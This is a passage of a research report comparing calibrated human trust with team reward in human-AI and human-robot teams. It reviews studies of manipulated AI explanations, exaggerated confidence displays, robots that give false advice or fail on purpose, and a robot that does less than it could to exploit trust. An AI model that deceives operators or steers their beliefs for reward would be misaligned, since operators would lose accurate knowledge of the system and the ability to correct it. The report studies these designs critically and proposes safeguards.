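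The researchers first recorded the decisions of 272 people who saw recommendations with explanations. The tasks were to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Neural networks trained on this data predicted between 65% and 79% of people's decisions, depending on the task. For each new case, the researchers chose a target decision, started with random explanation scores, and adjusted them to make the network predict that decision. The scores had to add up in favor of the AI's actual recommendation, but the procedure made no other use of the AI, so the resulting "explanation" had no connection with how the AI reached its answer.

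In the harmful version, the target was to predict a high income for every man and a low income for every woman, and to predict that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. The two text tasks had similar targets, based on a text's political leaning or the group it attacked. On three of the four tasks, errors were significantly more unequal between groups among people who saw these explanations than among people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. The evidence was weaker for toxic text (p < 0.1).

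The benign version used the same optimization and changed only the target, which came from a method that combines a person's judgment with the AI's and is generally more accurate than either. The manipulated explanations significantly raised accuracy on three tasks. The exception was again toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated both versions of the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and understandable as the standard ones, and trusted the AI about as much. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the manipulation. The evidence is indirect, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so couldn't compare them, and wasn't asked to rate whether the explanation seemed genuine.

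The benign version raised team reward while misinforming the operator. Suppose someone correctly predicts that a defendant won't reoffend after seeing an invented score for the defendant's age. They now believe something false about how the AI works, and they may rely on that belief in a case where nobody has chosen a helpful target.

### People can learn to correct a misleading number

An operator who uses an aid that overstates its confidence may, over time, learn to correct for the exaggeration. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well people can correct for misleading confidence. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving colored dots for a second. They then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by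 learning what the confidence meant. After each trial they found out whether their judgment was correct, and they earned a cent if it was.

The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence meant something different in each:

| Condition | When the AI was probably right | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
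| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI eventually judged its answers as accurately as people with the standard AI did. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Their acceptance of its right answers rose to 92%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The reversed condition was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

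Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which people convert the AI's confidence into their own estimate that it is right. The log-odds of that estimate are

b + wL,

where L is now the log-odds of the displayed confidence, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. After each trial, both b and w change in proportion to how far the result differed from the person's estimate. In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average. For a displayed confidence of 50%, that lowers a person's estimate from 65% to 13%.

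### Whether the gain would last

No experiment described here has tested whether people learn to discount an aid that keeps exaggerating its confidence for their benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues name adaptation over time as a question for future research. Li and Steyvers's results indirectly suggest that the gain in team accuracy would shrink as people gain experience with the aid.

The correction that people learn has the same form as the exaggeration, so it can undo the exaggeration exactly. An operator with w = 1/α and b = −β/α recovers the AI's original confidence. If α and β are both 1, this operator reads a displayed 80% as 60%, which is what an unexaggerated display would have shown. If the operator would have underused the advice at 60%, they would still underuse it when the display exaggerates.

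The designer could respond by retraining the networks on the more experienced operators and exaggerating confidence further, but the displayed confidence cannot exceed 100%. With α = 1 and β = 3, original confidence levels of 50% and 90% would appear as 95% and 99%. If the display rounded to the nearest 10%, as it did in the dots experiment, both would appear as 100%, and even a very experienced operator could not tell them apart.

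How quickly people adapt probably depends on whether they find out when the advice was wrong. The dots experiment gave feedback after every trial, and its confidence levels separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal judge could have scored 97%. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had gotten right and felt very sure of. With feedback after each conversation, the chatbot that had been right before changed the student's mind 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong did so 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

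Those students had only five conversations, and the experiment varied whether the advice was right, not how confident it appeared. Still, someone who doesn't notice that an adviser is always wrong seems unlikely to notice that it is somewhat overconfident. An aid that overstates its confidence might therefore keep its influence longest where operators rarely find out whether its advice was right, as with historical questions or career advice. Those operators would also be slow to notice if the advice got worse.

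People also learn little from feedback about why an adviser is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had received feedback on a consistently wrong chatbot rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). An operator who notices that an aid overstates its confidence may likewise be unable to tell whether the aid is faulty or working as designed.

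People can also discount an AI's stated confidence too much. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) asked people to bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI had correctly answered each of 60 invented questions. After 10 questions, one group saw five confident wrong answers in a row, followed by 45 answers with accurate confidence levels. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 for a group whose AI was calibrated throughout. After the five errors, it earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the other group. When the confident errors were all in math or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other subject.

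Dhuliawala and colleagues don't think this contradicts Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not look at effects over time. Five confident errors in a row are also more extreme than steady exaggeration. Because the AI went back to being calibrated, the caution people had learned was no longer appropriate. Constant exaggeration should be easier to correct for, as it was with the dots. An aid that kept adjusting its exaggeration to each operator would keep changing what its numbers meant, which could make them much harder to interpret.

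### The case for exaggeration and what the operator loses

People underuse good advice even when they have accurate information about it, and exaggeration can improve the outcome. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgment, not because they have too little confidence in the AI. An accurate display of the AI's confidence doesn't correct this overconfidence, but an inflated display can offset it. A patient presumably cares more about whether a diagnosis is right than about what the doctor thinks of the software. If the exaggeration keeps the confidence levels in order and the display is fine enough to show the differences, the operator can still see which advice is stronger.

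The argument is weaker when the operator has useful judgment to contribute. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 126 people identified the cities in photographs with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted more of the advice with the 80% display than with the accurate 70% display (70% versus 57%), but their accuracy improved less, by 7.2 points instead of 11.9. The 11.9-point gain brought average accuracy to about 77%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. The overconfident display removed much of that advantage because people adopted more of the AI's wrong answers.

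Advice that was right 90% of the time helped people who were right 64% of the time, even when it pushed them indiscriminately. When the gap in accuracy was only five points, the same push did harm. A designer who exaggerates the advice's confidence therefore has to know that the advice is much better than the operator's own judgment, and notice if that changes. The operator is unlikely to catch the mistake, since only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident.

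Telling people about the exaggeration did not restore their accuracy. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people, in which they described the AI's bias and gave feedback on 10 practice photographs. Of those shown the overconfident display, 74% now recognized the overconfidence. They adopted less wrong advice than people in the first experiment but rejected more good advice. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people given the same support and an accurate display. The dots experiment suggests that more practice could help, but people in that experiment only judged the AI and did not weigh its answer against their own.

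Exaggeration also misleads operators when the stakes change. With the wine glass, a 60% chance displayed as 80% would appear to pass the 75% break-even point. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest fitting α and β differently where mistakes are very costly, but that works only if the designer knows the stakes in advance.

Accurate confidence matters even more if people rely on the display instead of checking for themselves. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people a chatbot's answers to difficult medical questions. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each step of its reasoning did fewer web searches and followed fewer links than those who saw no scores. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

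Designers can address underused advice without making the aid exaggerate its confidence. In an experiment on online fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, with its prediction fully disclosed. Nobody then has to be persuaded to accept the confident predictions, but the operator no longer makes those decisions. Most of the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the predictions in the remaining cases added almost nothing.

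Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, keep the decision with the person and make the number more informative. They prove that a display can be accurate on average and still mislead a sensible person who combines it with their own view. Suppose an AI estimates the chance that patients have a disease at either 60% or 70%, and a doctor's own estimate is either low or high. All four combinations are equally common, and the actual rates of disease are:

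| | AI shows 60% | AI shows 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's estimate is low | 40% | 80% |
| Doctor's estimate is high | 80% | 60% |

The disease rates in each column average to the displayed number, so the AI is calibrated. But when the doctor's own estimate is high, the disease is more common at a displayed 60% than at 70%. A doctor who naturally worries more about the higher number will rank these cases in the wrong order.

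Their solution is to calibrate the display separately for each level of the person's own confidence, so the doctor would see 40%, 80%, 80% or 60%. They prove that with perfect alignment of this kind, a person can always reach the best decisions by giving higher numbers more weight. The aid would have to know the doctor's estimate before showing its own. In data from four tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with theirs, but this comparison across tasks doesn't test the effect of changing the display.

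## Where the two objectives agree, where they part, and how to combine them

The choice over a single wine glass shows how calibrated trust and team reward can conflict. The calculation below is original to this report but uses Chen and colleagues' choice rule and payoffs: 3 points for a success, −9 for a broken glass and 0 for an intervention.

### What a false belief is worth

As before, q is the robot's reliability and T is the operator's estimate of it. The operator stands back with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v = 12T − 9, and the team then earns 12q − 9 points on average. The expected reward is therefore

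R = (12q − 9)/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

The operator's belief affects only how often they stand back. If q is above 75%, every increase in T raises the reward, and if q is below 75%, every increase lowers it. These are the expected points per glass:

| True reliability | Operator believes 0% | Operator believes the truth | Operator believes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.71 |
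| 70% | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.14 | −2.86 |

When a robot succeeds 90% of the time, an operator who thinks it never fails earns more points than one who knows its true success rate, because the first lets it try 95% of the time and the second only 86%. When the robot succeeds 70% of the time, an operator who knows this still lets it try 35% of the time, which loses points, while one who thinks it always drops the glass loses almost none.

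False beliefs help here because they offset the randomness in the operator's choices. An operator who always picked the better option would earn 1.8 points with the 90% robot at any belief above 75%, and 0 points with the 70% robot at any belief below 75%. For a single decision like this one, then, either accuracy makes no difference to team reward or exaggeration increases it.

Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on why the operator sometimes steps in. Chen and colleagues' rule treats these interventions as random, but some operators may step in because they have noticed a sign that the robot will fail. Suppose the 90% robot drops a glass only when the stem is wet, and the operator spots half of the wet stems and steps in for those. The team earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.25 points per glass on average. If the robot convinces the operator that it never fails, the operator has no reason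 to check the stems. Without those interventions, the average reward falls to 1.8.

### When the robot is wrong about itself

Both objectives depend on the robot's estimate of its own reliability. Chen and colleagues give their planner the probability of failure as a known number, and they list as a limitation their assumption that a robot's capabilities never change.

Suppose a robot estimates its reliability at 90% but succeeds only half the time. If it were built for team reward, it would push the operator's belief toward 100%, and the team would lose 2.86 points per glass. If it were built for calibration, it would bring the belief to 90%, and the team would lose almost as much, 2.57 points. The loss would be only 1.06 points if the robot left the operator's estimate at 70%, and 0.14 if the operator knew the true rate.

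The opposite mistake leaves a good robot underused. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time but estimates its success rate at 50%, the team-reward robot would push the operator's belief toward zero and earn nothing. The calibration robot would earn 0.09 points per glass, compared with 1.54 if the belief were accurate.

An operator with the less extreme belief can recover sooner. Suppose each belief has the weight of 10 earlier attempts, and each failure counts as one more. An operator who starts at 90% drops below the break-even point after three failures in a row, since 9/13 is 69%. One who starts at 99% needs four failures, and the team loses another 9 points for the extra broken glass.

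Team reward can reveal errors in the robot's estimate, because the points come from what actually happens. A robot that expects to gain 1.71 points per glass and instead loses 2.86 has evidence that its estimate is wrong. The calibration formula does not reveal the error if the robot fills in q from its own estimate. The operator's trust and the robot's estimate are both 90%, so the computed gap is zero, but the real gap is 40 percentage points. A designer can fix this by updating q from the robot's results.

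### When the objectives coincide

The two objectives favor the same belief when the robot's reliability is 0% or 100%, because the true value is already at an end of the scale and can't be exaggerated. In the table-clearing experiments with people, the robot always succeeded, so raising trust as far as possible was best for both objectives, and the results can't distinguish between them.

At intermediate levels, the objectives favor the same direction of change when the operator's belief is on the wrong side of the break-even point. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time and the operator believes it succeeds 60% of the time, raising trust serves both objectives. They diverge once the belief reaches 90%.

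The objectives come closer together when the operator uses the same belief for many decisions with different stakes. Suppose the break-even point, c, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and relying on the robot is worth q − c. An operator who relies on it whenever c is below T earns an average of

qT − T²/2,

which is highest at T = q. Compared with a correct belief, the operator loses (T − q)²/2. Every error now changes some decision, so maximizing team reward also means minimizing the squared gap between trust and reliability.

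The break-even points for the objects on Chen and colleagues' table are 0 for the bottles, 2/3 for the can and 3/4 for the glass. Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time with each object. An operator who always picks the option they believe is better will get every choice right if they put the robot's success rate between 67% and 75%. With the glass alone, any belief from 0% to 75% is enough. For an operator who follows Chen and colleagues' choice rule, the belief with the highest expected reward is 0% with the glass alone and just under 60% with all five objects. Over the whole table, this operator's expected reward is 1.30 points with a true belief and 1.35 with the best false one.

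Future decisions matter for the same reason. Okamura and Yamada describe a trap in which people need new evidence to correct their trust but get none until they change what they do. An operator who thinks a 70% robot drops every glass will keep stepping in and never see it succeed. Correcting this belief would not raise team reward while the robot stays at 70%. But if an upgrade later brings it to 95%, the team forgoes up to 2.4 points on every glass until the operator lets the robot try again. A planner that accounted for the upgrade in advance would put more value on accurate trust.

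The two objectives also agree only if the operator has no other bias that a false belief about the robot could offset. In clear weather, Okamura and Yamada's drone was right 90% of the time, and people inspecting by hand were right 86% of the time. An operator who thinks their own accuracy is 95% will inspect by hand even if they know exactly how good the drone is. Falsely telling them that the drone is right 97% of the time would raise the team's accuracy to 90%. Showing them their own results would do the same by correcting their overestimate of their own accuracy.

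Finally, the reward has to reflect what the operator cares about. If it leaves out the partner's effort, a robot can maximize it by carrying one plate to get its partner to carry the rest.

### The earlier systems side by side

The systems differ in what they reward, how they influence people, and whether anyone has checked the effect on people's judgment.

| System | Objective | Means of influence | Effect on the operator's judgment | Tested on people? |
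|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone warnings, Okamura and Yamada | The better choice between drone and manual inspection | Warning after a doubtful choice | Better choices; beliefs about the drone not measured | Yes |
| Armor advice, Akash and colleagues | Less time lost through choices and deciding | Amount of information on the screen | Beliefs about the robot not measured | Yes |
| Level 3 car, Azevedo-Sa | Trust that matches the car's ability | Encouraging or warning messages | Shorter periods of miscalibration | Yes |
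| Table clearing by a robot that never fails, Chen and colleagues | Team reward | Order of tasks | Fewer interventions; no clear difference in average trust | Yes |
| Table clearing with deliberate drops, Chen and colleagues | Team reward | Failing on purpose | More accurate about the glass, less accurate about bottles | No |
| Shared shopping list, Lee and colleagues | Team reward and accurate beliefs | Showing what the robot can't pick up | More accurate about particular abilities | Yes |
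| Threat search, Guo and colleagues | Team reward, with or without a trust bonus | False advice to distrustful operators | Lower trust and poor use of the robot's information | No |
| Card game, Yu and colleagues | Team reward, with or without a trust term | False advice, some of it never exposed | The player can't learn how the robot behaves | No |
| Carrying plates, *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* | The robot's own reward | Doing less than it could | Wrong about the robot's costs | No, but a related pendulum task was |
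| Supervised robot, Zahedi and colleagues | Low cost of plans and supervision | Following expected plans until trusted | Higher trust, but outdated expectations of how the robot works | Yes |
| Altered confidence, Vodrahalli and colleagues | Accurate final answers | Exaggerated confidence | Better answers, wrong idea of the AI's confidence | Yes |

Researchers have studied false advice and deliberate failure mostly in simulation. The altered-confidence experiment is the clearest test with human participants of a system that improved the team's results by misinforming people. Only the car and shopping-list studies tracked whether people's trust or beliefs moved closer to what the machine could do.

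### Adding a penalty for false beliefs

A designer who values both objectives can look for a compromise. In their 2023 paper on reward shaping, Guo and colleagues total task reward and trust separately and plot each policy by its two totals. The best compromises form a Pareto front, the set of policies for which neither total can rise without the other falling. Guo and colleagues look for a policy on this front that gains trust while losing little task reward.

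The second total in that plot measures trust rather than accuracy, so replacing it with the calibration gap would give a different front. With the wine glass and a 90% robot, the front consists of every belief from 90% to 100%. At 90%, the operator is right and the team expects 1.54 points. At 100%, the operator is off by 10 percentage points and the team expects 1.71. Complete accuracy therefore lowers the team's expected score by 0.17 points, or about a tenth of the highest possible score.

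A robot could choose a point on the front by maximizing

R − λ|T − q|,

where λ is the number of points that a gap of 100 percentage points would cost. With the 90% robot and λ = 1, the best belief for the operator to hold is still 99.8%. With λ = 2 it is about 93%, and once λ reaches about 2.6 it is exactly 90%. A value of 2.7 is enough to remove the incentive to exaggerate at every level of reliability in this task. Larger stakes would require a larger λ.

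A penalty on the squared gap reduces the exaggeration without eliminating it, because the penalty is almost zero for small errors. With this penalty and λ = 20, the best belief is still about 94%.

Lee and colleagues' shopping robot already used a version of this objective. The penalty needs good estimates of both T and q. For the penalty to work, q must measure the robot's capability rather than its actual performance, because otherwise the robot could close the gap between T and q by performing worse.

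Combining the two objectives need not lower team reward when they don't conflict. In Guo and colleagues' threat search, adding the trust bonus to the robot that had no reason to give false advice changed its average mission reward only from −711 to −713, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Maximizing reward with accurate signals only

Another approach keeps team reward as the objective but forbids inaccurate signals. The robot can choose what to show and when, but everything it shows must match its own information. This rule is easier to apply than a penalty on the gap, because the designer can check a display against the robot's estimate without knowing what the operator believes.

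The rule is harder to apply to physical actions, which have no literal content. One possible test would rule out any action that makes the operator's estimate of any of the robot's abilities less accurate. This would rule out dropping a bottle on purpose, which makes people doubt a skill the robot has, but allow hovering above sweets that the robot can't pick up.

Even if it can display only accurate information, a reward-maximizing robot may correct under-trust but leave over-trust in place. Suppose the 90% robot can display either its true success rate or nothing. If the operator believes the rate is 70%, displaying the true rate raises the expected reward from 0.64 to 1.54 points, so the robot displays it. If the operator believes the rate is 95%, displaying the true rate would lower the expected reward from 1.65 to 1.54 points, so the robot displays nothing.

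Operators who understand the robot's incentive can learn from its silence. Suppose they know that its success rate is equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100%, and that it can show them the true rate. If it shows nothing, they might first estimate 90%. But a robot with a 100% rate would raise their estimate by showing it, so they can infer that a silent robot's rate is 80% or 90% and lower their estimate to 85%. A robot with a 90% rate would then also raise their estimate by showing it, so only a robot with an 80% rate would stay silent. This reasoning removes the advantage of silence, but it is hard to do while busy with a task.

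A simpler remedy, which would also work for the armor robot's images, is to tell operators the display rule in advance.

Giving operators evidence also makes the team depend less on their trust in the machine's conclusions. Akash and colleagues cite findings that automation for gathering and analyzing information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70% reliable. Automation that recommends or carries out decisions depends more on well-calibrated trust. An operator who can examine the evidence may also catch a robot's unintentional errors about itself, which a ban on inaccurate signals can't prevent.

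### Counting miscalibration as lost reward

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by defining calibration in terms of results. Okamura and Yamada's definition of over-trust, which depends on who would do the task better, is a step in this direction. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos go further. They define the trust calibration distance as

|G − g|,

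where G is the total reward a team would have earned by following the best opinion every time, and g is what it actually earned. By "trust" they mean observed reliance on an opinion.

They use this measure to evaluate an indicator that labels each opinion as one to trust or not. An opinion gets the label "trust" if it matches the best answer as estimated by a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option in each situation and learns from the reward. The bandit's inputs are the facts of the case, the team's provisional answer, and the human's and the AI's opinions where the data include both.

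Henrique and Santos tested the indicator on data from three earlier experiments. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from videos of colonoscopies, gaining a point for each correct diagnosis and losing one for each mistake. Over 8,619 diagnoses, the doctors scored 5,229 alone and 5,979 with the AI's advice, while the AI scored 6,303. The best of three bandit algorithms scored 7,858, which cut the calibration distance from 2,640 to 761. Overall, they report rewards 10% to 38% higher, but a different algorithm did best on each dataset, and some algorithms did worse than the original teams. No one saw the indicator while making a decision, so the study didn't test whether people would follow it or learn from it.

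The measure also counts bad luck as miscalibration, because G is based on the answers that turned out to be right. Suppose an operator knows that a robot succeeds with 90% of glasses and sensibly lets it take all of them. The team earns an average of 1.8 points per glass. If the operator knew in advance which glasses would fall, the team would average 2.7. By this measure the operator is miscalibrated by 0.9 points per glass, although their belief and choice are both correct.

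A score can even reward badly calibrated answers. In another of the datasets, people estimated the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their release. An estimate earned 100 points minus its distance from the outcome, which counted as 100% if the defendant violated the terms and 0% if not. For a defendant with a 32% risk, the accurate estimate of 32% earns about 56 points on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 68.

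The winning algorithm on this dataset may have done that. In the largest group, it earned 744,700 points, compared with 635,340 for the original teams. Its total equals 100 points for each of 7,447 defendants out of 11,000, and it did not change when the researchers shuffled the data 100 times. An algorithm that gave every defendant a 0% risk would produce this pattern if 7,447 of them kept to the terms. The calibration distance would then have fallen even though the algorithm did not distinguish between defendants.

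*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* also assumes that the team finds out promptly and accurately how each decision turned out. The paper acknowledges that feedback is often late, noisy or missing. In those cases, a designer would need another way to tell whether people's trust is justified.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that badly calibrated trust can also produce high reliance. Measuring calibration directly therefore requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. Lost reward is still a useful measure of how much reliance errors hurt the team, but it can't replace that comparison.

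### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt call their approach trust satisficing because it aims for trust that is good enough for the mission. It is meant for people and robots working together in dangerous places, such as a search after a disaster. During the mission, a team would estimate trust from signs such as how often people delegate tasks or override the robot, and compare that estimate with the level the current task requires.

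If people trust the robot less than the task requires, the robot can try to raise their trust with an explanation or an apology, or the human can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If the robot is becoming less suited to the task, it can warn people so that they trust it less. Before a mission, the team would agree on when control should shift between the human and the robot. For example, a slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need closer human control.

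The wine glass shows why reducing the need for trust can be better than changing beliefs. An operator who gives the robot a 70% chance of success should stop it, because the break-even point is 75%. Suppose the operator can instead keep a hand under the glass, which limits the loss from a drop to 2 points but takes effort worth 1 point. A supervised attempt is then worth

3T − 2(1 − T) − 1 = 5T − 3,

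which is positive when T is above 60%. The operator can now let the robot proceed without anyone raising their trust. If the robot really succeeds 90% of the time, the team earns 1.5 points per glass, compared with 1.8 without supervision, and the operator gets to see it succeed.

Enough trust is a weaker condition than accurate trust. An operator who believes 99% when the truth is 80% has enough trust for the glass, but would also let the robot take something that requires 95%. Webb and Hunt reduce this risk by rechecking what each task requires and by allowing for warnings. But a robot that only checks whether trust is high enough would have no reason to correct this operator.

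Some of the methods they recommend could also become steering. They describe trust priming as deliberately shaping people's picture of a robot before a mission to make good outcomes more likely. The content they suggest is accurate, such as training in how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, but a definition based on the outcome would also allow false reassurance that works. No team has yet tried all of their proposed framework on a mission. In the main supporting experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots, and changes in trust correlated with how closely people moved in step with the robot they used most.

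In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a designer who tried to maximize trust would have preferred the team that failed most often. Trust was highest, at 73.2 out of 100, in the scenario with the lowest task success, and lowest, at 38.2, in the scenario with the highest task success, 63.8%.

The starting values explain much of this reversal. The people with unreliable robots began with trust of 70, and those with the best robots began with 20. Trust rose more in the second group, by about 18 points compared with 3, but not enough to close the gap. But trust in robots with a reliability of 40% should have fallen, and it was still far too high after 2,000 time steps.

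The same simulation compares teams on a composite index that includes calibration. A team with 57.0% task success and a calibration error of 19.5 points scored 0.714, while the team with 63.8% success and an error of 52.1 points scored 0.700. Adding calibration to an objective can therefore change which team ranks first, and the designer has to decide whether better calibration is worth a lower success rate.

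### The objection to trust as a target

Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust is too narrow a goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, with fog over both paths and a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker was right to believe it, but this does little to show whether the decision was good.

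Benk and Sokol argue that relying on advice is only one way to handle uncertainty, since the hiker could also have waited, turned back or looked for higher ground. They add that calibration requires a right answer to judge the machine against, but nobody can know which path will avoid an injury. Calibration also assumes that people's goals stay fixed, although people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI can influence what they end up wanting. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to help people choose a strategy and decide which goals and alternatives matter, as well as pick an option.

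They object to calibration as a general-purpose goal, but accept that it works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people know the options and the possible outcomes. Most of the robot tasks compared here are small-world problems. The operator at the table can step in or let the robot take the glass, the glass either breaks or doesn't, and everyone knows how many points each outcome is worth. In that setting the robot's success rate is well defined, so an operator's estimate of it can be right or wrong.

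Outside such settings, the same difficulty is more severe for team reward. A designer has to say what counts as a success to measure calibration, but to maximize reward they also have to put a number on every outcome. For the hiker, the designer would have to decide how many minutes of walking are worth a given risk of injury, possibly before the hiker has thought about it. If a robot built for team reward can influence people's goals, it may also have an incentive to shift them toward goals that are easier to satisfy.

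Calibration can still help with the parts of a large problem that have checkable answers, such as whether the tool measures distances correctly. The hiker, however, was mistaken about which factors went into the recommendation. Lee and See's distinction between a machine's performance and its purpose covers this kind of mistake, which a single trust score does not capture. An on-screen note that the tool compares paths only by length would have given the hiker a reason to think about shelter, without changing how much they trusted its measurements.
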